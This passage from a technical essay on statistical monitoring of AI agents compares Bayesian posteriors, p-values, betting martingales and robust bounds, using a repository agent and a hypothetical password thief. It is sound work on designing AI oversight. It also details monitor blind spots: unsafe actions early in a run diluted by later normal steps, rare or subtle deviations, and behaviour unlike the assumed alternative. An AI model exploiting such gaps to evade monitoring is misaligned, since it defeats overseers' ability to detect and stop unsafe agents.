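On pictures of tiles, however, it did worse than chance. The real defects looked so different from intact tiles that they scored as unrealistic. This is worrying for a safety monitor, because real unsafe behaviour unlike anything in the records would also get a low score. The method also needs a few labelled real anomalies to set the detector's threshold and the starting guess, so a monitor without any would have to set both arbitrarily.

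Researchers have since tried other ways to control the quality of synthetic anomalies. In *TrajAD*, people reviewed 500 of the runs and agreed with the anomaly-type label in 96% of cases. This is good evidence that the labels are accurate, but not that real agents fail in these ways. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), which studies ship tracks, argues that explicit rules for where to insert anomalies, and how severe to make them, are "fundamentally impossible" because there is no correct answer to check them against. It instead uses a language model to rate how plausible an anomaly would be at each moment of a track. This replaces the designer's guess with the language model's, which may be better informed but is no easier to verify.

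### Learning the unsafe policy from the run

The unsafe policy can also come from the run itself. A crude method is to pick the policy that best fits the finished run. For the ten-step run, that policy reads with probability 0.6, writes with probability 0.2, and runs tests and calls the network with probability 0.1 each. But a policy chosen this way always fits at least as well as the normal model, so the probability of safety can never rise above the prior, however normal the run.

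The monitor avoids this problem by averaging the likelihood of the run over every constant policy, meaning every set of four probabilities that an agent might use at all steps. A few of these policies fit the run very well, but most fit badly and pull the average down. The policies are weighted by a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of spreading weight over sets of probabilities. In its even version, every set has equal weight.

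The average has a simple formula. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, use it to check counts in online experiments, for instance whether a website is assigning visitors to its test groups in the intended proportions, and trace it back to a 1967 paper by Good. If there are K possible actions and the run of T steps contains them n₁, n₂, …, n_K times, then with even weights

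P(trajectory | unsafe) = (K − 1)! × n₁! × n₂! × … × n_K! / (T + K − 1)!

For the ten-step run, this is 3! × 6! × 2! × 1! × 1! / 13!, or about 1.39 × 10⁻⁶. The Bayes factor is 2.94, which raises the probability that the agent is acting safely from 0.5 to 0.75.

The monitor can compute the same answer one step at a time. Before each step, the unsafe model gives each action the probability (times seen so far + 1) / (steps so far + 4), so an action becomes more probable each time the agent takes it. At the start, every action has probability 0.25, as in the uniform model. After six reads in a row, another read has probability 0.7 and a network call has probability 0.1.

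Averaging corrects one of the worst faults of the uniform model. Ten reads in a row favour safety by a Bayes factor of 6,300 when the unsafe model is uniform, but by only 1.7 when it is the average. After twenty reads, the averaging model has adapted to an agent that only reads, and the probability of safety drops to 0.06.

In the long run, the averaging model detects any constant policy that differs from the normal one. Lindon and Malek prove that the logarithm of the odds against the normal model then grows at a rate per step that converges to the KL divergence, which is how much the log-likelihood under the agent's true policy exceeds that under the normal model, on average per step. For the imagined thief it is about 0.145. If the thief takes 100 steps in exactly its usual proportions, the averaging model multiplies the odds against safety by about 6,800. A monitor that knew the thief's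 policy from the start would multiply them by 1.9 million, about 280 times as much, because it would not have to learn the policy. Subtle departures take longer to detect. In a simulation by Lindon and Malek with three outcomes, the true probabilities were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and the assumed ones were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The odds against the assumed probabilities took 144 observations to reach 20 to 1.

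Evidence of safety builds up much more slowly, because some constant policies are very close to the normal one and predict a normal run almost as well. The hundred-step run that matched the normal model exactly has a Bayes factor of about 700 against the averaging model and 8 × 10¹⁷ against the uniform one. The smaller factor seems far more sensible for 100 ordinary steps.

The averaging model still requires the designer to make choices. Lindon and Malek mention that people who expect small departures from normal behaviour can put more weight on policies close to the normal one. If the designer does this for the repository agent, with the normal model counting for as much as four observed steps, the Bayes factor for the ten-step run rises from 2.94 to 10.3 and the probability of safety from 0.75 to 0.91. As with the uniform model, the result also depends on how the log divides the actions.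 Constant policies ignore the state, so the model treats a network call the same way whether or not the agent has just read a password.

### Goals nobody listed

A list of harmful goals may leave out the one the agent has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their 2020 method handles only finite sets of goals, and *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which infers intentions from a few demonstrations, describes this limitation as typical of Bayesian methods. If behaviour driven by an unlisted harmful goal is even less likely under the listed goals than under the normal model, the monitor will count it as evidence of safety.

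*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A classifier trained to separate healthy patients from patients with dangerously high blood pressure labels a patient with dangerously low blood pressure as healthy, because such low readings are rare among healthy patients but even rarer among the known sick patients.

Their solution is to mix the known anomalies with artificial ones spread uniformly over all possible readings. In their experiments, a classifier trained this way did better on 19 of 24 kinds of anomaly that were absent from its training data. For denial-of-service attacks on a computer network, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) rose from 0.35 to 0.79. The classifier also did better on five of the seven kinds it had trained on.

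The monitor can mix its unsafe models in the same way, with the designer's list in place of the known anomalies. Let w be the weight of a vague model, such as the uniform or averaging model:

P(trajectory | unsafe) = (1 − w) × P(trajectory | listed goals) + w × P(trajectory | vague model)

Both terms are positive, so the total is at least w times the likelihood under the vague model. The mixture's log-likelihood is therefore at most log(1/w) below the vague model's. With a weight of 0.1, this gap is at most 2.3, so an incomplete list can inflate the odds of safety by at most a factor of 10 compared with using the vague model alone. This limit holds for a run of any length if the monitor mixes the likelihoods of complete runs. If it mixed the probabilities afresh at each step, it could lose up to log(1/w) at every step.

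The table gives the probability that each of several runs is safe, starting from a prior of 0.5. The mixture weights the thief model at 0.9 and the averaging model at 0.1.

| Run | Uniform | Thief | Averaging | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten-step run | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Eight reads, two network calls | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Twenty reads | Above 0.9999 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
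| 100 steps that match the normal model | Above 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The thief model fails on the twenty reads because a thief wouldn't read that much without doing anything else. The mixture's probability of safety falls more slowly than that of the averaging model alone, but it is down to 0.01 after thirty reads. On the other three runs in the table, adding the vague component changes the thief model's estimate by less than 0.02, so adding it seems well worthwhile.

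A monitor might also extend its list of possible goals during the run. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang et al., 2024) models how people guess which of several hundred words somebody is spelling with lettered blocks. The program proposes words that would complete what the agent has built so far, and drops those that the agent's next moves make implausible. If the blocks spell "ink", it might propose "pink", then drop it when the agent puts a T on top of the P. This method was about as accurate as checking every word and needed far less computation.

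A program that proposes goals to fit the evidence could find a harmful goal to explain almost any behaviour. To guard against this, the method weights each proposed goal by its prior probability and corrects for how likely the program was to propose it. But the prior probabilities came from the frequencies of English words, and there is no comparable frequency data for harmful goals.

The mixture's guarantee is also only relative to its vague component, which may itself predict the agent's behaviour poorly. Suppose an agent takes 100 ordinary steps and then makes two network calls in a row. By then the averaging model has learned to predict normal behaviour, so the Bayes factor is still about 130 in favour of safety. A designer can add a component for agents that change their behaviour partway through a run, which takes a little weight from the other components.

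## Testing whether behaviour is normal without giving a probability of safety

Every unsafe model is partly a guess, and changing the guess can move the probability of safety for the same run from 0.81 to 0.19. A monitor can avoid this by testing the normal model alone. It can then report how unusual the run would be for an agent acting safely, instead of a probability of safety.

The best argument for testing whether behaviour is normal without giving a probability of safety is that people can check the test's false-alarm rate. The designer can hold back some records of safe runs, apply the test to them and see whether it raises alarms at the intended rate, such as 5%. Nobody can check a posterior of 0.19 this way, because that would take a collection of unsafe runs. Knowing the false-alarm rate also helps a company decide whether it has enough staff to review the alarms. With 1,000 safe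 runs a day and a 5% rate, it will have about 50 harmless runs to review each day.

A test can also reveal that the normal model doesn't fit an agent's behaviour when a posterior would not. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019, first published 2015) point out in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* that a posterior over candidate behaviours measures how likely they are relative to one another, not whether any of them is correct. If an agent does something that neither the normal model nor the unsafe model describes, the probability of safety may still be high. A test can reject the normal model in this case because it doesn't need an alternative model.

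### The p-value of a run

The designer chooses a test statistic, a number computed from the run that should be higher for more suspicious runs. The p-value is the probability that a safe agent would produce a number at least as high as the one observed. Suppose the statistic is the number of network calls. A safe agent makes at least one network call in ten steps with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, so the p-value of the ten-step run is 0.096. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, the test raises no alarm.

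The p-value of 0.096 means that about one safe run in ten contains a network call. It isn't the probability that the agent is safe, though with some further assumptions a p-value can put a limit on that posterior probability. The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare unsafe runs are as well as on the cut-off, so a cut-off of 0.05 doesn't mean that 5% of alarms are false.

Counting network calls only catches agents that use the network. A more general statistic is the average surprise per step, computed from the run's log-likelihood. Nobody can tell whether a raw likelihood of 4.08 × 10⁻⁶ is low without something to compare it with, so the designer simulates many ten-step runs from the normal model, computes the surprise of each, and finds where the observed run falls among them. About 10.7% of safe runs are at least as surprising as the observed run, so the p-value is 0.107.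 The simulated runs are the same length as the observed run, so a long run doesn't look suspicious merely because it is long.

This test cannot catch ten reads in a row, because that is the least surprising run possible. Every safe run is at least as surprising, so the p-value is 1. A two-sided version measures how far the average surprise is above or below the entropy. This is the typicality test with a tolerance set by simulation instead of the arbitrary 0.3 used earlier. Only 3.4% of safe runs are at least as far from the entropy as ten straight reads. The table gives the p-values of three runs under each test.

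| Run | Number of network calls | Log-likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten-step run | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.20 |
| Eight reads, two network calls | 0.004 | 0.053 | 0.084 |
| Ten reads | 1 | 1 | 0.034 |

All of these tests stay within their false-alarm rate, but they flag different runs. With a cut-off of 0.05, the network-call count flags only the run with two network calls, typicality flags only the run of ten reads, and the log-likelihood test flags nothing. A designer could use all three, but raising an alarm whenever any p-value fell below 0.05 would push the false-alarm rate above 5%. Dividing the cut-off by three keeps the rate to at most 5%, but the ten reads are then no longer flagged.

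### Testing an agent whose behaviour depends on the state

The probabilities of a real agent's actions change from state to state, so to simulate complete runs, the designer would also need to simulate the test suites and servers. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's method avoids this by using the states from the real run. At each step, the monitor draws artificial actions from the normal model's probabilities for the agent's actual state. After 100 steps, it has the agent's 100 actions and many artificial sequences of 100 actions for the same states.

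The monitor scores each sequence, and if the agent follows the normal model, its score should be similar to those of the artificial sequences. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy take the difference between the agent's average score and that of one artificial sequence, and use the other sequences to estimate how much such differences vary by chance. They prove that the distribution of these differences approaches a bell curve in long runs. It can be skewed early on, so they fit a curve that allows for skew and calculate the p-value from it.

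The designer has to supply the score. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy require that no wrong hypothesis about the agent's behaviour score higher on average than the true one. Many scores meet this condition but still give some wrong hypotheses the same average as the true one. A perfect score would give every wrong hypothesis a lower average, but it is unclear whether one exists in general, so they combine several imperfect ones. They also recommend weighing the p-value together with other evidence. Another drawback they mention is that the method only uses observations of the agent and never puts it in a situation that would show how its behaviour differs from the hypothesis.

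### Three alarm rules for a robot swarm

Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025), in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, compared several ways of turning the probabilities of single actions into an alarm. Their robots spread out to watch over an area, each moving to cover the part nearest to it. In every test run, one robot was an antagonist that tried to keep the others from observing a particular region. Because the robots keep their distance from one another, the antagonist could drive the others away by moving into the region.

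A neural network learned how likely each movement was, given the shape of the area and the positions of the other robots. Its training data was 37,249 actions from 350 normal simulated runs. Wenger and colleagues set the alarm thresholds on 100 further normal runs, aiming to falsely flag at most 5% of normal robots. They then tested the rules on 1,000 simulated runs for each of five kinds of antagonist.

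The simplest rule raised an alarm at any single action whose likelihood fell below a threshold. Under this rule, a normal robot could cause a false alarm with every action. If 5% of normal actions fall below the threshold and the actions are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 40% after ten actions and 92% after fifty, the maximum length of a simulated run. The next rule counted the unlikely actions and used the binomial distribution to judge whether the count was abnormal for a run of that length. But it treated an action just below the threshold the same as a nearly impossible one. The last rule averaged the log-likelihoods of all the robot's actions so far, so either one extreme action or many slightly odd ones could trigger it.

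As expected, the single-action rule raised too many false alarms. The binomial rule raised fewer, but only the average stayed within the 5% limit, and it also caught at least 80% of each kind of antagonist. These two rules differed most clearly on a "spoofing" robot that broadcast false positions. The other robots saw normal movement until it reached its target, then one sudden jump. A single unlikely action was not enough to trigger the binomial rule, but the jump was so unlikely that it lowered the average enough to raise an alarm.

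The average did less well in tests with real robots. The area was smaller, which made the jump smaller, and the average sometimes missed it. The single-action rule, which the simulations had ruled out, caught nearly all the spoofing robots in these tests. Averaging can also clear a robot that was correctly flagged. In one simulated run, the monitor flagged an aggressive antagonist at the start but cleared it after several normal moves let its average recover.

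The same thing can happen to the repository agent's monitor. Two network calls have a p-value of 0.004 in a run of ten steps but 0.26 in a run of 100. An agent that steals a password in its first ten steps and then works normally for another ninety will probably pass a test of the whole run.

### Checking after every step

A monitor that has to stop an agent in time must check it during the run. But an ordinary p-value is valid only for a trajectory length fixed in advance, and checking it repeatedly gives a safe agent many chances to trigger a false alarm. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, the practice of trying one analysis after another until something looks significant.

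The solution, which goes back to a 1939 thesis by Jean Ville, is to imagine a gambler who bets against the normal model. As *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) explains, the gambler starts with one dollar and stakes everything at each step, at odds that would be fair if the normal model were true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the model.

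Suppose the gambler suspects the password thief. Each action then multiplies the gambler's money by its probability under the thief model divided by its probability under the normal model. A read multiplies it by 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92, and a write does almost the same. A test run multiplies it by 0.86 and a network call by 10. If the agent is safe, the average multiplier is

0.60 × (0.55/0.60) + 0.25 × (0.23/0.25) + 0.14 × (0.12/0.14) + 0.01 × (0.10/0.01) = 1

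so the gambler can't expect to gain. The gambler's money is a test martingale, a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and has an expected next value equal to its present value whenever the normal model is true.

Ville's inequality states that if the normal model is true, a test martingale ever reaches c with probability at most 1/c. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars. Every bet is fair, so the average final sum can't exceed one dollar. If the gambler reached 20 dollars in more than one run out of twenty, those runs alone would bring the average above one dollar. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the run lasts and however often the monitor checks. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most α, the monitor raises the alarm at 1/α. More generally, a running measure of evidence with this guarantee is called an e-process.

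After the ten-step run, the gambler has about 4.3 dollars, well short of 20, so the monitor raises no alarm. In a run of eight reads and two network calls, the gambler would have at least 49 dollars after the second call, and the monitor could stop the agent at once.

The 4.3 is also the reciprocal of the Bayes factor for the thief model, which was 0.232. Shafer and colleagues show that this reciprocal relationship holds in general, so a Bayesian and a tester can calculate the same number. The Bayesian combines it with a prior of 0.5 and concludes that the agent is probably unsafe. The tester, who has no prior, lets the agent continue because the number is below 20.

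The most money the gambler ever held overstates the evidence. If the network call had come first, for example, the gambler would have reached 10 dollars before falling back to 4.3. Shafer and colleagues give formulas for shrinking the maximum to a fair measure of evidence. They also show that its reciprocal, here 0.1, is a valid but conservative p-value.

### Why the gambler needs an alternative

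The false-alarm guarantee holds for any fair bet, even a useless one. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, give the example of a bet that always returns exactly the stake, which never raises an alarm, true or false. To catch unsafe agents, the gambler has to bet on actions that they take more often than safe agents do.

How fast the money grows depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier under the agent's real policy. If the agent is exactly the thief the gambler assumed, that average is the KL divergence, 0.145 per step, and the gambler reaches 20 dollars after about 21 steps. Suppose instead the agent is the more single-minded thief from before, with β = 2, which reads in 80% of its steps and makes a network call in fewer than 3%. It still uses the network more than twice as often as a safe agent, but the payouts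 on network calls don't make up for the losses on reads. The gambler loses about 2.6% per step, so the alarm will probably never sound. A gambler who knew this thief's policy would need only about 25 steps to reach 20 dollars.

Gauthier and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents in an environment that changes with their actions. Their test checks whether agents keep to a specified policy, using the same products of ratios. With several agents, the threshold becomes the number of agents divided by α, so that the chance of any false alarm in the whole group stays below α. The policy that the monitor bets on has no effect on this guarantee. If that policy is the true one, the average time to an alarm is at most

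(log of the threshold + C) / KL divergence per step

where C is the largest change, up or down, that one action can make to the logarithm of the evidence. For the thief, C is log 10 and the bound is 37 steps.

Small departures from normal behaviour take far longer to detect than large ones. Gauthier and colleagues simulated a football game on a small grid in which the attacker sometimes played more timidly than its target policy. Detection time grew with the inverse square of the departure, so halving the timidity made detection take about four times as long. For the repository agent, detection quickly becomes impractical. If the agent acts as the thief in only one step out of ten, chosen at random, and as normal in the rest, even a gambler who knows its exact policy needs about 925 steps.

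A gambler who doesn't know which alternative is true can split the starting dollar among several. In a simulated chase between predator and prey, Gauthier and colleagues did this for a predator that mixed random movement with pursuit in unknown proportions. The false-alarm guarantee still held, and detection time still followed the inverse-square rule. Splitting the dollar averages over unsafe policies, as a Bayesian would, and the designer must still decide which policies to include. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the alternative in a related test can't be "any departure at all", because departures could then be arbitrarily small and the test might never reject.

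### Normal models with a range of probabilities

So far we have assumed that the normal model is exactly right, but a model learned from data never is. Kurečka and colleagues therefore use a range of probabilities in the model and require every bet to be fair throughout that range. Suppose it is unclear from the records where between 1% and 2% the rate of network calls per step lies for a safe agent. A bet that pays 10 for a network call would be too generous at 2%. The monitor can use 0.10/0.02 instead, so that a network call multiplies the money by 5 and any other action multiplies it by 0.90/0.98. The gambler then ends the ten-step run with 2.3 dollars, compared with 4.2 for the same simplified bet at exactly 1%. Allowing for the uncertainty makes the test slower, but its guarantee still holds.

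Monitors of this kind have been tested in 925 cases, with 300 runs each. In all 148 cases where the model was right, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. These tests used models of the environment, not of an agent, but the theory applies to any model that predicts one of finitely many outcomes.

How quickly a monitor raises the alarm depends on what it can bet on. In the windy-line example, an agent walks along a row of 13 cells, mostly trying to go left, while a wind that the model leaves out pushes it to the right. A monitor given information about the wind in advance would raise the alarm after about 130 steps on average. A monitor that could use the agent's position but had to learn which way to bet took about 350 steps. A monitor that learned a separate probability for every cell and direction took about 2,100 steps, because it had to learn the wind's effect afresh in each cell.

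Another monitor, which could use only the probability the model had given each outcome, took about 1,200 steps to detect the wind. When the agent tried to go left and right equally often, this monitor could not detect the wind however long it ran. The wind made improbable outcomes more common in one direction and less common in the other, and the two effects cancelled. A log-likelihood test uses the same information, so it would fail in the same case.

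### Monitors that learn from labelled runs

A monitor with records of both good and bad runs can learn which bet to make. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts from the scores that a verifier, such as another language model, gives an agent's work after each step. A classifier trained on labelled runs learns to tell the scores of successful runs from those of unsuccessful ones, and its output is used to estimate the likelihood ratio. The labels record whether the final answer was correct, so these experiments are about competence. Sadhuka and colleagues mention detecting unsafe runs as a possible further use.

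An estimated ratio may not be a fair bet, so raising an alarm at 1/α no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from data. They find the highest value the evidence reached in each of a separate set of successful runs, then choose a threshold that few of these values exceed. On one set of questions, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, *E-valuator* flagged 78% of the unsuccessful runs and 31% of the successful ones. An alarm based directly on the verifier's scores flagged 84% of the unsuccessful runs and 60% of the successful ones.

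Only the classifier needs unsuccessful runs. The threshold comes from successful runs alone, so this method could calibrate any score using only safe records. With the paper's settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler method that raises an alarm whenever the verifier's score drops below one fixed threshold. This method also assumes a labelled set of runs for calibration, although the false-alarm calculation uses only the safe ones. On mathematics problems, *E-valuator* caught more of the wrong answers, but the fixed threshold caught them sooner, after about half the steps.

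The verifier mattered more than the choice between these methods. With a verifier trained on the kind of harm in question, the monitors caught almost all harmful outputs. With a general-purpose safety classifier as the verifier, they caught fewer than 80% in conversations where people were trying to provoke a language model. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with the probabilities that the language model gave to the words it wrote. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this caught around half of the wrong answers, compared with over 90% for a trained verifier. This is not quite a test against a model of normal behaviour, because the probabilities measure how sure the language model was of its own words. But it does suggest that a step's improbability is a poor guide to whether it is wrong.

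### Whether evidence is always comparative

The statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober argue that observations are evidence only for one hypothesis over another. On this view, an improbable observation doesn't count against a hypothesis unless some rival hypothesis makes it more probable. Every ten-step run is improbable under the normal model, and nobody would reject the model for that reason. A p-value is meant to avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as extreme as the one observed, but most of those outcomes didn't happen, and "extreme" has no clear meaning without a rival hypothesis.

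A network call by the repository agent in a one-step run has a p-value of 0.01, which is low enough to raise an alarm. But if unsafe agents avoid the network, as in the earlier example, the call is evidence of safety.

The usual reply is that people often find out that a model is wrong before they have a better one. Model checking, or model criticism, is meant for finding this out, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy cite a 1980 paper on it by the statistician George Box. Box thought that scientists needed both Bayes' rule to draw conclusions within a model and significance tests to discover that the model was inadequate. Rejecting a model can also be useful without a better one to replace it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that an observer who keeps rejecting its hypothesis could build a new one, or fall back on a cautious plan that limits the worst outcome. A company could similarly pause an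 agent whose behaviour nobody can explain.

Results about betting partly support Royall and Sober. Shafer and colleagues show that any fair bet defines an alternative hypothesis, with payoffs equal to the likelihood ratios between that alternative and the model under test. Kurečka and colleagues prove that for any alarm rule whose false-alarm guarantee holds throughout a run, there is a betting rule that raises the alarm at least as early. So a tester who claims to have no alternative in mind can do no better than some bettor who has one. Even the two-sided typicality test is better at detecting some kinds of unsafe agent than others.

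The remaining dispute is whether the tester has to believe in the alternative, and the tester seems to have the better case. If the thief model is wrong, the betting monitor may miss an unsafe agent, but it won't exceed its false-alarm rate. A Bayesian who uses the same wrong model can get a probability of safety that is far too high or far too low, with nothing to limit the error. In exchange for the limit on false alarms, the tester accepts that an agent that hasn't triggered the alarm may still be unsafe, and that the test gives no probability that it is.

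### What a perfect normal model leaves open

Another objection applies even if the normal model is exactly right. Le Lan and Dinh note that there are infinitely many ways to mark off a region that contains 95% of normal cases and call everything outside it an anomaly. The normal model determines how large the flagged region may be, but not where it should lie. An alarm that went off at random in one run out of twenty would have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% and would be worthless.

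Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on how we record it. With unlimited data, a sound method should therefore give the same answer after any change of representation that loses no information. Likelihood and typicality tests fail this requirement. In the log with a hundred equally probable actions, for instance, all ten-step runs have the same likelihood, so both tests give every run a p-value of 1 and neither can raise an alarm.

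A likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem if the change affects both models equally, because the effect cancels. The gambler who bets on the thief would still have 4.3 dollars after the ten-step run in the finer log. But a tester can use a likelihood ratio only if they have specified an alternative model.

Le Lan and Dinh recommend building prior knowledge into the method explicitly. For the repository agent, the designer knows that a password thief has to get the passwords out of the company, which is a good reason to count network calls. The designer could not have learned this reason from safe runs alone, however many there were.

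## Bounding the probability of safety over many unsafe models

With a prior of 0.5, the probability of safety for the ten-step run has ranged from 0.19 to 0.91 across the unsafe models used so far. A monitor can compute the posterior under every prior and unsafe model that seems reasonable, then report the lowest and highest results instead of a single probability.

Reporting a range makes the most sense when nobody knows the prior or how unsafe agents behave. A single number then depends on choices that nobody can defend, and readers can't tell how much. A range shows them. It can also show that a disagreement about the unsafe model doesn't matter. If a company pauses agents whose probability of safety is below 0.5, and the whole range is above 0.5, the company needn't settle which unsafe model is right. If the range includes values on both sides of 0.5, the company can't decide from this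 run without better information about unsafe agents.

Statisticians call this approach robust Bayesian analysis. Berger defines it in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The usual procedure, which Bose describes in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, is to replace a single prior with a class of priors and find the range of answers over the class. If the range is small, the answer is robust. Berger also covers classes of likelihoods, which a monitor needs when the unsafe model is uncertain.

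The sensitivity can be severe even when the data are good. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee, 2025) compares two models of the same simulated data, one with an upward slope and one without. Making the priors on the models' parameters much vaguer reduced the Bayes factor in favour of the slope from 2,465 to about 10 but hardly changed the fitted parameters.

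### The best-fitting unsafe model

Let C be the class of policies that an unsafe agent might follow. An unsafe model gives each policy in C a weight and averages their likelihoods. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so whatever the weights are,

P(trajectory | unsafe) ≤ largest value of P(trajectory | π) for any policy π in C

and therefore

Bayes factor ≥ P(trajectory | normal model) / largest value of P(trajectory | π) for any policy π in C

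The Bayes factor reaches this minimum when all the weight is on the policy that best fits the run.

Suppose C contains every constant policy. The best-fitting one matches the action frequencies in the ten-step run and gives the run a likelihood of 1.87 × 10⁻⁵. The normal model gives it 4.08 × 10⁻⁶, so the Bayes factor is at least 0.219. With a prior of 0.5, the probability of safety is therefore at least 0.18. The thief model's Bayes factor was 0.232, so replacing that model with any constant policy could lower the Bayes factor for this run only slightly.

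The best-fitting policy is a valid worst case, but using it can't raise the probability of safety above the prior. The table gives the bound for four runs.

| Run | Lowest Bayes factor | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.9 | Prior 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten-step run | 0.219 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| Eight reads, two network calls | 0.00025 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Ten reads | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
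| 100 steps that match the normal model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

The upper end of the range is less informative. Some constant policies never use the network, so they give the ten-step run a likelihood of zero. An unsafe model made up only of these policies would raise the probability of safety to 1. To get a useful upper end, the designer must also limit how badly the unsafe model may fit, for instance by excluding any model that predicts the run worse than the uniform model does. With that exclusion, the Bayes factor lies between 0.219 and 4.28.

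If people also disagree about the prior, with estimates from 0.9 to 0.999, the probability of safety ranges from 0.66 to 0.9998. Including the averaging model weighted towards normal behaviour, which has a Bayes factor of 10.3, would raise the upper bound only to 0.9999. A company that pauses agents below 0.5 can let this one continue, but one that requires 0.99 can't decide, because the chance that the agent is unsafe could be anywhere from 0.02% to 34%. For the run with eight reads and two network calls, the same choices give a range from 0.002 to 0.9994, which covers almost every possible probability.

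The range is narrower if the designer has a good first guess. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study the range of posterior probabilities when a prior may be partly wrong. Their class contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε) × first guess + ε × contamination

where ε is how much of the guess may be wrong. Applied to the repository agent, the first guess is the thief model and the contamination can be any constant policy. With ε = 0.1 and a prior of 0.5, the probability of safety after the ten-step run lies between 0.19 and 0.21. With ε = 0.5, it lies between 0.18 and 0.32. Even a designer who is only half confident in the thief model would therefore conclude that the agent is more likely unsafe than safe, if the prior of 0.5 is right.

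### How many policies to allow

The bound protects only against policies in the class, which is a reason to make the class large. But the best-fitting policy in a larger class fits the trajectory better, which lowers the bound.

Suppose the ten-step run began with its six reads, followed by the two writes, the test run and the network call. Suppose also that the unsafe agent can switch once, at any point, from one constant policy to another. The best-fitting such agent always reads for the first six steps, then follows a fixed mixture of the other three actions. The run's likelihood under this agent is about 0.016, so the Bayes factor can be as low as 0.00026. This lower bound is more than 800 times smaller than the bound for agents that never change policy.

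If the class contains every policy, one of them produces exactly this sequence with probability 1. The lowest Bayes factor is then the likelihood under the normal model, 4.08 × 10⁻⁶. With a prior of 0.5, the probability of safety could be as low as four in a million. Even ten reads in a row, the most probable run, gets a bound of only 0.006, and longer runs get lower bounds. The bound is useless here because it is low for every run.

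Scripts are hard to exclude, even though it may seem unlikely that an unsafe agent would follow a script of exactly these ten actions. The state must include the history if the agent can change its behaviour partway through, and then no state occurs twice in a run. A policy can therefore assign probability 1 to whatever the agent did in each state, so any class that lets the probabilities vary freely from state to state has the same problem.

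The problem comes from choosing the policy after seeing the run. An unsafe model that gives every possible script equal weight in advance assigns every sequence the same probability, so it is the uniform model, with a Bayes factor of 4.28. The same class of policies therefore gives a probability of safety of 0.81 when the scripts are weighted equally and 0.000004 when all the weight is on the script that matches the run. A useful bound has to restrict either the policies or the weights before the run starts.

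### A bound from the p-value alone

A monitor that has only a p-value can also bound the Bayes factor. If the null hypothesis is true (here, that the agent is safe), a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the alternative is true, low values should be more common, so *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) models the p-value with the density ξ × p^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1. At ξ = 1 all p-values are equally likely, and smaller values of ξ put more of them near zero.

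The Bayes factor in favour of safety is then 1 / (ξ × p^(ξ−1)). Setting the derivative to zero shows that it is lowest at ξ = −1/ln p, where it equals

lowest Bayes factor = −e × p × ln p

This bound holds for p below 1/e, or about 0.37. For higher p-values, the lowest Bayes factor is 1. A p-value of 0.05 gives a lowest Bayes factor of 0.407, so from a prior of 0.5 the probability of safety is at least 0.29. With the same prior, a p-value of 0.01 gives a probability of at least 0.11.

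These figures show why it is a mistake, though a common one, to read a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance that the null hypothesis is true. Sellke and colleagues illustrate this with simulated drug trials in which half the drugs have negligible effect. Of the drugs with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23% have negligible effect, and typically close to 50% do. A p-value near 0.05 is at most about 3.7 times as probable for an effective drug as for an ineffective one.

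The 23% is lower than 0.29 because its calculation allows every effective drug to have exactly the effect size most likely to produce a p-value near 0.05. The formula excludes such cases, and Sellke and colleagues say the class of priors that includes them is arguably much too large. They restrict the class for the same reason that the repository agent's designer excludes scripts.

*Testing Precise Hypotheses* (Berger and Delampady, 1987) had already found the same gap between p-values and posteriors over wide classes of priors, for both normally distributed and two-outcome data. *Lower Bounds on Bayes Factors for Multinomial Distributions* (1990) extended the result to counts of several outcomes, such as counts of the repository agent's actions. The ten-step run fits this pattern, as its lowest Bayes factor over constant policies (0.219) is about twice its p-value on the log-likelihood test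 (0.107).

Sellke and colleagues recommend their formula for checking whether a model fits when there is no explicit alternative, which is the monitor's situation. They acknowledge that the formula favours the alternative. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, describe the result as a best case for the alternative, but still think reporting it would mislead people less than reporting the p-value alone.

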